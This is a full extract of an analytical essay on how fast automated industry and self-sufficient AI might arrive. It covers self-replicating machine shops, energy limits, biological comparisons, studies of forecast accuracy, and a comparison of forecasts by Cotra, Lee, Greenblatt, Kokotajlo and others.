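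He gets around the last two by importing. By weight, an Autofac's inputs would be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. The machines would eventually build windmills and a steel mill, so that each new Autofac would need only a "starter pack" of about a kilogram from outside. But he hopes to have a billion Autofacs after three years, which would take a million tonnes of starter packs. The ordinary economy would have to double its output of starter packs every five weeks to match the growth in Autofacs.

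The energy supply is a bigger problem for the five-week figure. An Autofac uses 3 kW continuously. Ordinary solar panels averaging 3 kW over the year would weigh roughly 750 kg, 15 times as much as the machine shop. Windmills would need a different amount of material, but their number would also have to double every five weeks.

Readers of Feynman's post also doubted that the shop would run unattended. One had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. The machines often ran for six hours or more without people, but some needed frequent attention. Feynman's calculation is a good estimate of how fast small machine tools could cut the parts for more machine tools, but it is much too optimistic for industry as a whole, because most of the equipment that industry needs is outside the shed.

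### Limits from energy

Binder's interview with Forethought also takes up thermodynamic limits on growth. For living things, Complexity's *Chris Kempes on The Physical Constraints on Life & Evolution* describes speed limits that come from the energy needed to make or repair an organism's parts. A simple energy budget shows how such a limit works. Suppose each kilogram of a system collects power P, spends R of it on repairs, and needs energy E to make another kilogram. Then it can grow no faster than

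g = (P − R) / E.

Growth stops when repairs take all the power. Today's solar panels need roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Even if an economy used all of their output to make more panels, its solar capacity could grow by only about 100% a year, compounded continuously, and would take at least eight months to double. Construction delays and any other use of electricity would make doubling take longer.

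Duckweed runs on sunlight and doubles in a day or two, so the eight-month limit isn't a law of physics. Its leaves are thin, wet and short-lived, and they grow without a furnace, whereas a solar panel has to survive outdoors for decades and making one requires melting and purifying silicon. Solar-powered industry could double much faster if engineers found a flimsier collector that took far less energy to make, but improving the robots that install today's panels wouldn't remove the limit.

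Energy also limits how long fast growth could last. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that each robot uses 100 watts, as a human body does, and that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That would support about 10¹⁴ robots. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots takes 30 doublings, or about seven months at one doubling a week. Nuclear or fusion power would not raise this limit indefinitely, because the waste heat would eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

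### What animals get from their food

Rats and flies have much less closure than they seem to. They can't make all their own amino acids or vitamins, so they eat organisms that have already made them. These nutrients are like the "vitamin parts" that NASA's factory would have to import. A rat in a barn is therefore more like a workshop with a well-stocked supplier nearby than an industry that starts from ore.

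Even *E. coli* depends on its diet for its record speed. It doubles in 17 minutes in a rich broth that supplies amino acids, but takes about an hour on sugar and mineral salts because it has to make all its amino acids itself.

Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria are a fairer comparison because they build their bodies from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. They carry their own instructions and controls and, like von Neumann's constructor, both follow the instructions and copy them. Duckweed is far better evidence than a rat that a physical system can copy itself from simple materials without people. It also doubles about as fast as a fruit fly of similar mass, which shows that high closure need not make copying slow.

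The comparison still favours the plant. Carbon dioxide and water come to it, while industry has to dig up ore, often from deep underground, and separate out the metal. Living things are also made mostly of a few common elements. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots could eventually be made that way too, which would eliminate many of the mines in the network, but no one has designed such a robot.

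### A cell makes only more cell

A bacterium can copy itself quickly partly because one process makes nearly all its working parts. *E. coli* has about 4,300 kinds of protein, and it makes every one by joining the same 20 amino acids into chains, most of which fold into shape by themselves. Ribosomes build these chains, each adding about 20 amino acids a second. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids, so it can make the proteins for another ribosome in about six minutes. Forethought makes a similar comparison between a factory's equipment and its yearly output.

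Industry has nothing like a ribosome. A machine that draws copper wire can't cast an engine block or purify silicon, so each job needs its own equipment. A colony of bacteria only has to make more bacteria to double, but an automated industry has to make everything it uses, from furnace linings to software.

Bacteria and flies also can't build things like power stations. Davidson and Hadshar accept that useful replicators must be able to make the machines that make all other machines. They suggest these replicators might multiply first and then switch to building by instinct, or take instructions from AI. A fruit fly can't take instructions from AI, because no code exists for writing them. A replicator that could build anything would probably copy itself more slowly, but animals give no basis for estimating how much more slowly, because no animal has that ability.

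### Nanotechnology and engineered life

The last stage of the industrial explosion Forethought describes is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of structures at or near the scale of atoms. If the scaling argument holds, these machines could copy themselves very fast, but the hard part is making the first ones.

Freitas and Merkle describe a proposal by the physicist Richard Feynman, Carl's father. An operator would use a remote-controlled machine shop to build a quarter-size copy, then use that copy to build another a quarter of its own size, and so on. Ten steps would shrink a one-metre shop to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Teague's *1/N Feynman Machines as a Path to Ultraminiaturization* works through a similar scheme as a thought experiment.

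Manufacturing methods would have to change as machines get smaller. Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* points out that heat spreads so quickly in tiny parts that it is harder to melt one spot without melting its surroundings. Near the atomic scale, builders would need something more like electroplating than machining. Freitas and Merkle expect the first device that assembles molecules to be large and very slow, because it would have to swing a big instrument into place for each tiny part. We therefore can't infer how long nanotechnology would take to develop from how fast it would work once mature.

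Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* attributes the lack of attempts to build a compact self-copying machine to a "giggle factor", meaning that people find the idea absurd. That may explain some of the neglect, but embarrassment alone probably would not have put off every investor if the first few steps had looked profitable.

Engineers could instead start with cells, which already copy themselves. Researchers can now culture and modify the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*. A more ambitious idea is to breed large numbers of small, fast-growing organisms and turn their mass into larger working animals, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. This would avoid the global supply chain for motors and gearboxes, but nobody knows how to design an animal that could build a factory. Modifying microbes to make chemicals and materials is more realistic, and could speed up part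 of an automated industry without replacing the rest.

### Aircraft, birds and the time it takes to design a replicator

Lee's counter-analogy is that aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody can build a bird. An airliner flies faster and carries far more, but it can't find its own fuel, heal a damaged wing or reproduce. Engineers matched the function they wanted and left the others to airports, mechanics and factories.

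This is a good argument against estimating a machine's replication time from an animal's. The abilities that engineers left out of aircraft are the ones that self-sustaining production needs. But in an automated industry, an aeroplane doesn't need to reproduce or repair itself, because other machines can build and repair it. Lee's comparison is therefore stronger against tiny all-purpose replicators than against a network of specialised factories.

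Evolution had billions of years to produce today's organisms, but we can't turn that into an estimate for engineers. Engineers could be faster, because evolution had no goal and every intermediate form had to survive. Some steps may also be easier than their late arrival suggests. In Quanta's *The Joy of Why* (2025), the biologist Will Ratcliff discusses experiments in which single-celled yeast evolved into multicellular clusters in his laboratory, and many-celled life may have arisen several times in nature. But evolution tested enormous numbers of designs at once, and engineers have never built even a simple cell from raw chemicals.

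Organisms therefore give no reason to shorten Binder's or Forethought's estimates for the first doubling, which will depend on today's furnaces, mines and power stations. But they are evidence against the claim that replication must always take a year or more. A forecaster could reasonably expect machines to double in days eventually without knowing whether engineers will need ten years or several centuries to design such machines.

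## How accurate have forecasts by analogy been?

Forecasts by analogy have done moderately well for familiar kinds of events, such as pay disputes or building projects. In the best-known experiment, experts who compared a conflict with similar ones predicted its outcome correctly 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Researchers have also scored hundreds of old technology forecasts, but most came from general judgement or extending a trend, so they are poor evidence of how accurate analogies are.

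### How disputes end

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Each expert listed similar cases, rated how closely each resembled the target conflict, and matched its outcome to one of that conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then based the forecast on the case the expert had rated most similar.

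*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) describes what are probably the same eight conflicts. They include a takeover battle between two American phone companies, a nurses' dispute, and a 1975 standoff between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Participants chose the outcome from a short list, so random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Green disguised the names and threw out answers from anyone who recognised the real case.

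Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, which is only 6% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, or 25% of the way. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, or 44% of the way. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

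The 60% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because experts were not randomly assigned to that group. Some conflicts were much easier to forecast than others. Students using unaided judgement were right only 5% of the time about a protest by Dutch artists, but 64% of the time about the nurses. If experts knew more analogies for the easy conflicts, the best-prepared group would have scored well with any method.

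Another method, role-playing, did at least as well without analogies. When Green had students act out the conflicts, 62% of their 105 forecasts were correct. But role-playing isn't a practical way to forecast the growth of an industry, which can't be acted out in a short session.

Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* also reports an experiment in which novices imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how often each decision would occur. Their 89 forecasts were no more accurate than 96 from novices who just picked the decision they thought most likely. The benefit of structured analogies therefore seems to come from remembering real cases whose outcomes are known. A forecaster who imagines 100 worlds with capable robots has no known outcomes to use.

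### Project costs and schedules

Reference-class forecasting uses many past cases instead of one or two. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large public works, turned this idea into a procedure. The planner collects similar projects, calculates how far each overran its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to make an overrun acceptably unlikely.

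Suppose a robot maker plans to build a factory in 12 months, and ten comparable factories overran their schedules by 0, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 100%. Adding 20% to the schedule would have been enough for five of the ten, and adding 40% would have been enough for eight. A company willing to accept an even chance of being late would plan for 14.4 months, and one willing to accept only a one-in-five chance would plan for 16.8. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes the traditional practice as adding a fixed contingency, often 10%, regardless of how similar projects turned out.

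Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005, based on a study of how inaccurate demand forecasts for public works had been. The study gave planners good reason to distrust the usual methods, but it didn't show that reference classes would do better. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, a case study of an Australian road authority, found little evidence on how accurate the method was, even though more planners were adopting it.

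In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare reference classes with two common alternatives. These were Monte Carlo simulation, which runs through many random versions of a project, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from progress so far. They found that reference classes gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

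Reference class forecasting depends on having enough similar projects, and similarity is hard to define. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, used interviews to identify six properties that make projects comparable, then tested the method on 52 real projects. A narrow class contains closer matches but fewer of them. Requiring a match on six properties would probably leave no projects to compare with the first automated copper mine.

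The method's data also tend to leave out abandoned projects, which have no final cost. Planners who know that a reviewer will add 40% can lower their first estimate to compensate, and builders who receive the extra money may spend it. Finally, the method needs an existing plan to correct. A robot maker could use it to estimate how much to add to a 12-month schedule, but nobody has a detailed schedule for an industry without people.

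### Scoring old technology forecasts

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight judges from a range of scientific fields rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

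The judges passed about 45% of the forecasts. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, but no other field did better than 50%. The judges gave high marks to forecasts of the business use of computers and low marks to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items. If they meant that this share would come true, they were very overconfident. But he says it's hard to tell how good 45% is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same list. Predicting that businesses would use computers took less insight than predicting satellite broadcasts to people's homes.

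In the largest study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues used a stricter test of timing. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened and missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. By this rule, about 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer forecasts did.

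Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for robots to spread has almost the same 30% margin, since 15 years plus or minus 30% is 10.5 to 19.5 years. If it were a typical long-range technology forecast, it would have about a one in seven chance of being right. Its chances may be better, because Lee counts only from when a fully capable prototype exists, and many of the old forecasts must have failed because nobody ever built one.

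Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while methods based on expert opinion were best at predicting whether it would. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so adding time to every technology forecast would make many of them worse. Planners can correct construction schedules by adding time because overruns are so common.

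Forecasts that could be checked were hard to find. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project began with 310 checked forecasts. An extension drew 2,279 more from 300 documents, of which only 1,055 (46%) could be checked. The checkable forecasts may well be the more careful ones.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

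Most of the difference from Fye's 14% probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in any developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or fielded it experimentally. It could arrive at any time before 2020 and did not have to be widely used. Seven of the nine assessors who rated the prediction of a robotic scout vehicle gave it full marks, which required only one such machine. By a similar standard, a prediction made in 2000 that humanoid robots would exist by 2025 was correct, even though they were not staffing factories by then.

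Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about sensing, computing and command scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Albright suggested that computer forecasts did well because the costs of the underlying technology were already falling steadily in 1967. If he is right, people can forecast the software for an automated factory more reliably than its furnaces and mines.

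Their review of earlier work includes a small study with a clearer baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is decent evidence of skill, though mental health care has little in common with manufacturing.

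Coefficient Giving later looked for systematic studies of long-range forecasts and found that the few available, including these, shared serious limitations. For example, none compared analogies with other methods. Kahn and Wiener may well have had analogies in mind, but readers can't tell which ones from their list of 100 inventions.

### Trend lines

An extrapolated trend and the analogy used to justify it can fail separately. We could forecast the price of humanoid robots by extending the trend in their own past prices, or by assuming that it will fall as fast as the price of solar panels did. The extrapolation fails if the robots' price trend changes, but the analogy can fail even if both trends stay steady, because the two prices may fall at different rates.

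Researchers have tested extrapolation more thoroughly than analogy because they can do it with old data. They fit a formula to the data available at some past date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Wright's law is another name for the experience curve. Under Moore's law, in this general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

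*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that when one formula gave too high or too low a forecast, the other usually did too. There is a simple reason for this. Wright's law makes cost C depend on cumulative production X, so that C = aX^(−b). If production grows steadily, with X = X₀e^(gt), then

C = C₀e^(−bgt),

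which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of bg. The two formulas give different forecasts only when production speeds up or slows down.

A robot boom would be such a case. If the cost of a robot halves with every three doublings of cumulative production, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years, both formulas predict that the cost will halve every six years. If cumulative production then starts doubling every year, a $100,000 robot would cost $25,000 six years later under Wright's law and $50,000 under Moore's law. Forethought's industrial explosion depends on costs falling about as fast as Wright's law predicts, so the close result in the historical tests is only mild support for it.

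Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how large the errors of Moore's law should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of typical size K and a trend estimated from m past yearly changes, the variance of the error after τ years is

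K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from mistakes in the estimated trend, which matter more the further we extend it. With K = 0.1 and m = 5, a typical error is a factor of 1.4 after five years and a factor of 2.7 after twenty. We have only a few years of prices for humanoids, and most of those are for machines that went to laboratories, so m is small and we don't know K.

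Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors for very different technologies followed the same pattern once they adjusted for the size of the shocks. A forecaster can therefore use the record of 53 technologies to judge how wrong a new trend might be. This is one of the better-tested kinds of analogy, but it applies to the price of a product that already exists.

In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of energy costs with forecasts from models based on experience curves or time trends. Neither kind of forecast formally used analogy. The models' forecasts were closer to the actual costs in 2019, but in almost every case both kinds of forecast underestimated how fast costs would fall.

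The table separates the main studies by what they tested.

| Study | What produced the forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Armstrong | Analogy with a few named cases | 46% correct, against 32% for unaided experts |
| Batselier and Vanhoucke | A reference class of past projects | More accurate than simulation or progress tracking |
| Albright | General judgement | About 45% correct after 33 years |
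| Fye and colleagues | Many methods, including trends and expert opinion | 38–39% correct up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | General judgement and fiction | Average score of 0.76 after 20–30 years |
| Farmer and Lafond | Trend extrapolation | Errors that grow in a predictable way |
| Meng and colleagues | Trend models against expert opinion | Models closer, both usually too pessimistic |

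Only the first two rows test analogy in any form, and neither of them concerns how fast a technology develops or spreads.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In recent years, forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded from newer test results that the median expert on its panel was probably still underestimating progress substantially.

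Superforecasters may have given the later date partly because they drew analogies with slow progress in the past. They usually begin with a base rate, and bold claims about AI had had a poor record for decades. But they also knew less about the field than the experts did, which could explain the difference just as well. It's impossible to tell from the dates alone, because one person might choose 2035 after remembering earlier disappointments and another after extending a line through a few years of test scores. To find out, researchers would have to sort the forecasters' written explanations by method and then compare how accurate each group was.

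Moving every automation forecast earlier to correct for these errors would also be a mistake, since car and technology executives expected self-driving cars too soon. Forecasts of factory robots have more in common with those about cars, because a robot has to encounter rare faults in a real workplace one at a time, whereas an AI can take a mathematics test thousands of times in a day. Better AI should still help with both robots and cars.

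### Events without precedent

None of these studies measured how well analogies forecast an event that had never happened before. Green and Armstrong's experts could remember other pay disputes and takeovers, and project managers had dozens of finished projects to consult. Their success depended partly on the old and new cases having the same possible outcomes, as when a takeover bid succeeds, fails or ends in a compromise. The first industry without people might have an outcome that nobody has considered.

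We therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how often forecasts by analogy will get the decade right, since the 46% accuracy came from choosing among a few options. The procedure may be more useful here. Forecasters can still write down several cases before settling on an answer, rate how similar they are, and have someone else derive the forecast. This would at least make it harder to pick a favourite number first and then find an analogy to support it.

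Testing analogies on new events would be difficult but possible. Researchers would have to find forecasts that people made beforehand, pick out those that named an analogy, and include forecasts of things that never happened. They couldn't disguise the first Moon landing or the first nuclear reactor and ask today's experts to predict it, because everyone would recognise it. Most old forecasts are too vague to use in such a test. Forecasters in 2026 could make later tests easier by stating which cases they relied on and what dates those cases imply.

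Forecasters who use a separate reference class for each familiar part of the interval still have to add the estimates together. Suppose the interval consists of four steps that each take three years on average, with a typical error of one year. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical error for the full 12 years is 2 years. If a single cause, such as unreliable robot hands, delays every step, the typical error is 4 years. Forecasters can use past factories to estimate how late each step is likely to run, but not whether all four will run late together, because those factories had people who could work around the robots' limitations.

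## How long do current forecasters expect it to take, and why do they disagree?

Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee's median forecast is about 2076, and he thinks it may never exist. Most other recent forecasts are closer to Cotra's, though several concern easier milestones. The 40-year gap between Cotra and Lee comes more from their disagreement about when machines will be able to do the work than from their disagreement about how long industry would then take to use them.

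### Cotra's dates

When Cotra proposed the milestone in January 2026, she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in the first quarter of 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries. She expects companies to automate the physical supply chain and the software side at the same time, and AI to become much more intelligent in general.

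In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she divides automation into three steps. A field reaches adequacy once machines could produce anything at all in it without people. Farming hasn't reached it, because tractors raise yields but would stand idle if nobody could work on the land. A field reaches parity when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing all the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only make a strong computer play worse.

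Cotra applies these steps to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Her last milestone, AI production supremacy, requires much more than self-sufficiency: human involvement would worsen the results of mining ore, generating energy or any other task with a measurable physical result.

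Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Ryan Greenblatt's median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. AIs can't matter more than people in production until they can produce something without people, so Greenblatt's median for adequacy, which is close to self-sufficiency, can't be later than mid-2032. Yet in the discussion with Lee, Greenblatt calls self-sufficiency a "10-year 50% forecast", which puts it more than three years after that. Greenblatt's dates seem to depend quite a lot on how the question is framed.

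Greenblatt's median for research parity is early 2031. He puts a milestone much like production parity in late 2034, but his version also requires AIs to matter more than people in fighting wars. It requires fully autonomous manufacturing. He mostly doesn't allow for governments trying hard to slow AI down.

### Lee's dates

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. His median estimate is 50 years. He bases his forecast on self-driving cars and sidewalk robots, which took longer than he and others expected.

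The chance he gives to "never" explains little of his late date. If that chance is 15%, leaving those cases out makes his median the year by which he gives a 42.5% chance. Linear interpolation between 10% at 20 years and 50% at 50 years puts that about 44 years away, rather than 50.

### Forecasts built from stages

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), a Less Wrong post, gives a date for each stage. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

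1. AI starts building its own successors in 2028–2032.
2. It makes robots useful for most work two or three years later, in 2030–2034.
3. Manufacturers spend another three to five years converting existing industry to make robots. By 2034–2039, automated industry can build as much computing capacity as human industry can.
4. If automated industry then doubles every year, its capacity grows a thousandfold by 2044–2050.

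The post bases the third stage on the car industry and the boom in AI data centres. It says chip and server makers took five or six years to reshape their industry, but doesn't explain why robots, which need a wider range of parts, would take less time. One reader expected mass production to start before AI made robots profitable, because investors had been willing to fund data centres early. The author replied that AI data centres existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them didn't reach a trillion dollars a year until some years after the profits became visible.

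The twenty years in the title are an upper bound that applies if AI remains slow to learn. The author gives a 50% chance that AI progress takes off by 2032 without help from robots.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gives a much shorter estimate. The project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI transform industry in about a year. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues started with how fast economies converted to war production in the 1940s, then guessed that superintelligent AI could manage the change about five times faster. Companies would buy or partner with car factories and pay millions of people to work in them, and AI would instruct each person by phone. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also begins with AI-directed human labour.

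The factor of five comes from comparing people. Kokotajlo thinks Elon Musk builds up factories perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, who are much better at it than ordinary managers. To him, this suggests that people are nowhere near the limit, so a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is a reasonable argument that better management would help, but it doesn't show by how much. American military aircraft production grew by an average factor of 2.1 a year during the war. Growth at five times that continuous rate would multiply output by about 41 a year, or double it every ten weeks. American synthetic rubber production grew that fast in 1943, but only because it started from almost nothing.

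Kokotajlo says lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new tools would delay all this "enormously", and "that's why it takes a whole year". He thinks wartime production figures already include much of this delay.

A commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion, also starts from the war but assumes only human managers. He guesses that humanoid production could grow from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years, or tenfold every year. But he describes aircraft production as rising tenfold in one to two years and then doubling yearly. If robots followed that path, with 18 months for the tenfold rise, output after five years would be about 1.1 million a year.

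### Forecasts of capable robots

Other forecasts cover only the first part of the interval. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and got 0.4%.

Doubts about the cost of running AI lowered this number more than doubts about robots did. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would exist in large numbers by 2043 if the necessary AI did. Raising that to 100% lifts the total only to 0.67%. They gave a 16% chance that AI would become cheap enough to run, based largely on the computing power they thought a human brain needed. The 16% now looks too low because, as Binder points out, AI already does many office tasks for far less than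 a person costs. He adds that nobody can yet price an AI able to do everything.

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has questions about more specific abilities. In June 2026, 19 forecasters on the site gave a combined estimate of 13 August 2030 for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. Building a computer presumably means assembling bought components. If so, the task is close to the easiest of NASA's milestones, which is copying from finished parts, and falls far short of making the chips.

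In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, that forecast, on *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, had risen to 74%. Unitree already sells a small humanoid for about $13,500, so the uncertainty is probably more about whether such a robot can learn from video than about its price.

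In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario from November 2025, household robots reach the reliability and adoption of Waymo's 2025 taxis between 2028 and 2030, and do several basic physical jobs by 2032. Lee uses Waymo to warn that such machines spread slowly, while this scenario suggests household robots could match its progress within five years.

| Forecast | Start | End | Interval | Method | Main analogy |
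|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | AI and its industry could continue without people | Probably under 10 years | Judgement | Language models, which learned many skills together |
| Lee | 2026 | The same | Median of 50 years | Judgement and analogy | Delivery robots and self-driving cars |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Early 2026 | AIs matter more than people in AI production and war | Median of under 9 years | Judgement, updated on AI progress | None for factories |
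| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | AI builds its successors | Automated industry matches human capacity to build computing | 6–7 years | Adding stages | Car industry and data-centre boom |
| Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours | Superintelligence | A large robot economy | About 1 year | Wartime speed, times five | Second World War |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023, if the AI steps succeed | Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% within 20 years | Multiplying probabilities | Human bodies |
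| Metaculus | June 2026 | A robot on sale can build a computer | About 4 years | Pooled forecasts | None stated |

### Capability or adoption?

Cotra allows a couple of years between AIs being able to handle their whole supply chain and actually doing so, which leaves about eight years for AIs to gain that ability. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype robot with all human physical abilities to at least 100 million robots, which leaves 30 to 40 years to develop the prototype.

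| Forecast | Capability | Years until then | Years from then to the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AIs could run their whole supply chain | About 8 | About 2 |
| Lee | A robot with all human physical abilities | 30–40 | 10–20 |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Robots useful for most work | 4–8 | 3–5 |

By this subtraction, differences over adoption account for 8 to 18 years of the gap between Cotra and Lee, and differences over capability for the other 22 to 32. Substituting Lee's adoption time would raise Cotra's total to 18–28 years, while substituting hers would lower his only to 32–42. The Less Wrong post's adoption time is close to the roughly four years Binder expects electricity generation to take to double.

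The subtraction is rough because Cotra and Lee start the adoption period at different points. Lee starts it with a single prototype. Cotra expects that if the last abilities take several years to arrive, companies will already have used earlier AI to automate most of the supply chain. Much of what Lee counts as adoption therefore happens during Cotra's first eight years. They disagree partly about whether companies will build robots in large numbers while the technology is still improving or wait until it works properly.

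Greenblatt also explains that the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. If two delays are independent, and each is equally likely to last 1, 2 or 9 years, the median of each is 2 years but the median of their total is 10. Subtracting the first delay's median from the median total would give 8 years for the second delay, instead of 2. In Greenblatt's own forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at remote research are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years, assuming that research parity comes before 2035. Lee's 30 to 40 years for the prototype may be too high for the same reason.

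On capability, Cotra and Lee disagree more about robot bodies than about AI's cognitive abilities. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that anyone will have built robots by then that have good enough hands and run for years without constant repair. Cotra thinks better software would make today's robot bodies much more useful.

Others expect sufficiently capable AI to take longer to arrive. One researcher writing for Epoch AI gives a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. Even with Cotra's view of adoption, that estimate would lead to a median more than ten years later than hers.

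### How quickly AI could learn physical work

Cotra's forecast of a short gap between automating AI research and automating production depends on AI becoming much better at learning. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects automated research to produce systems that need orders of magnitude less data to learn skills, including operating robots, mining and making chips. After that, automating production would mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

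The Less Wrong post assumes the opposite. Its AIs think 100 to 1,000 times faster than people, but they learn deep new skills only when a person or another AI trains the next model. Each round of training takes weeks to months, most of it spent waiting for computers. Faster rounds need more computing power, and the post forecasts that growth in computing power will slow from about 2032, partly because the machines that print advanced chips are scarce. People would have to run much of industry while the AIs worked through one engineering problem after another.

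If AI learns the way the Less Wrong post assumes, Lee's worry about tacit knowledge is serious, because every unfamiliar fault in a chip plant could require another round of training. If it learns as Cotra expects, a robot might learn to handle a new fault in only a few attempts. Current AI is closer to the first case, since Cotra herself says that AI agents still lag behind people at learning on the job. Her forecast therefore depends on an improvement that hasn't happened yet but might not take decades.

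### Has a growth trend begun?

Cotra asked whether forecasters should simply extrapolate a yearly doubling of capable robots. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it begins, because costs fall steadily as production rises, but he thinks reliability is a separate problem that more production won't necessarily solve.

They also disagree about whether today's humanoids belong on the graph. Denain and Rivière count 16,000 made in 2025. If no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 with production doubling every year, or in early 2032 at the recent rate of fourfold growth a year. If today's robots do belong on the graph, a simple extrapolation gives dates close to Cotra's.

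But most buyers are laboratories and schools, and Denain and Rivière themselves consider the recent growth rate an anomaly. If only one in a hundred of the 2025 robots could do useful work, and the number of useful robots made doubled every year, their total would pass 100 million in 2044. That is still decades before Lee's median, so he must also expect the doubling to start late, stall or produce robots that still need people. Brooks similarly considers scaling in general orders of magnitude harder than getting a machine to work for its first few dozen customers.

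### How many people would still be needed?

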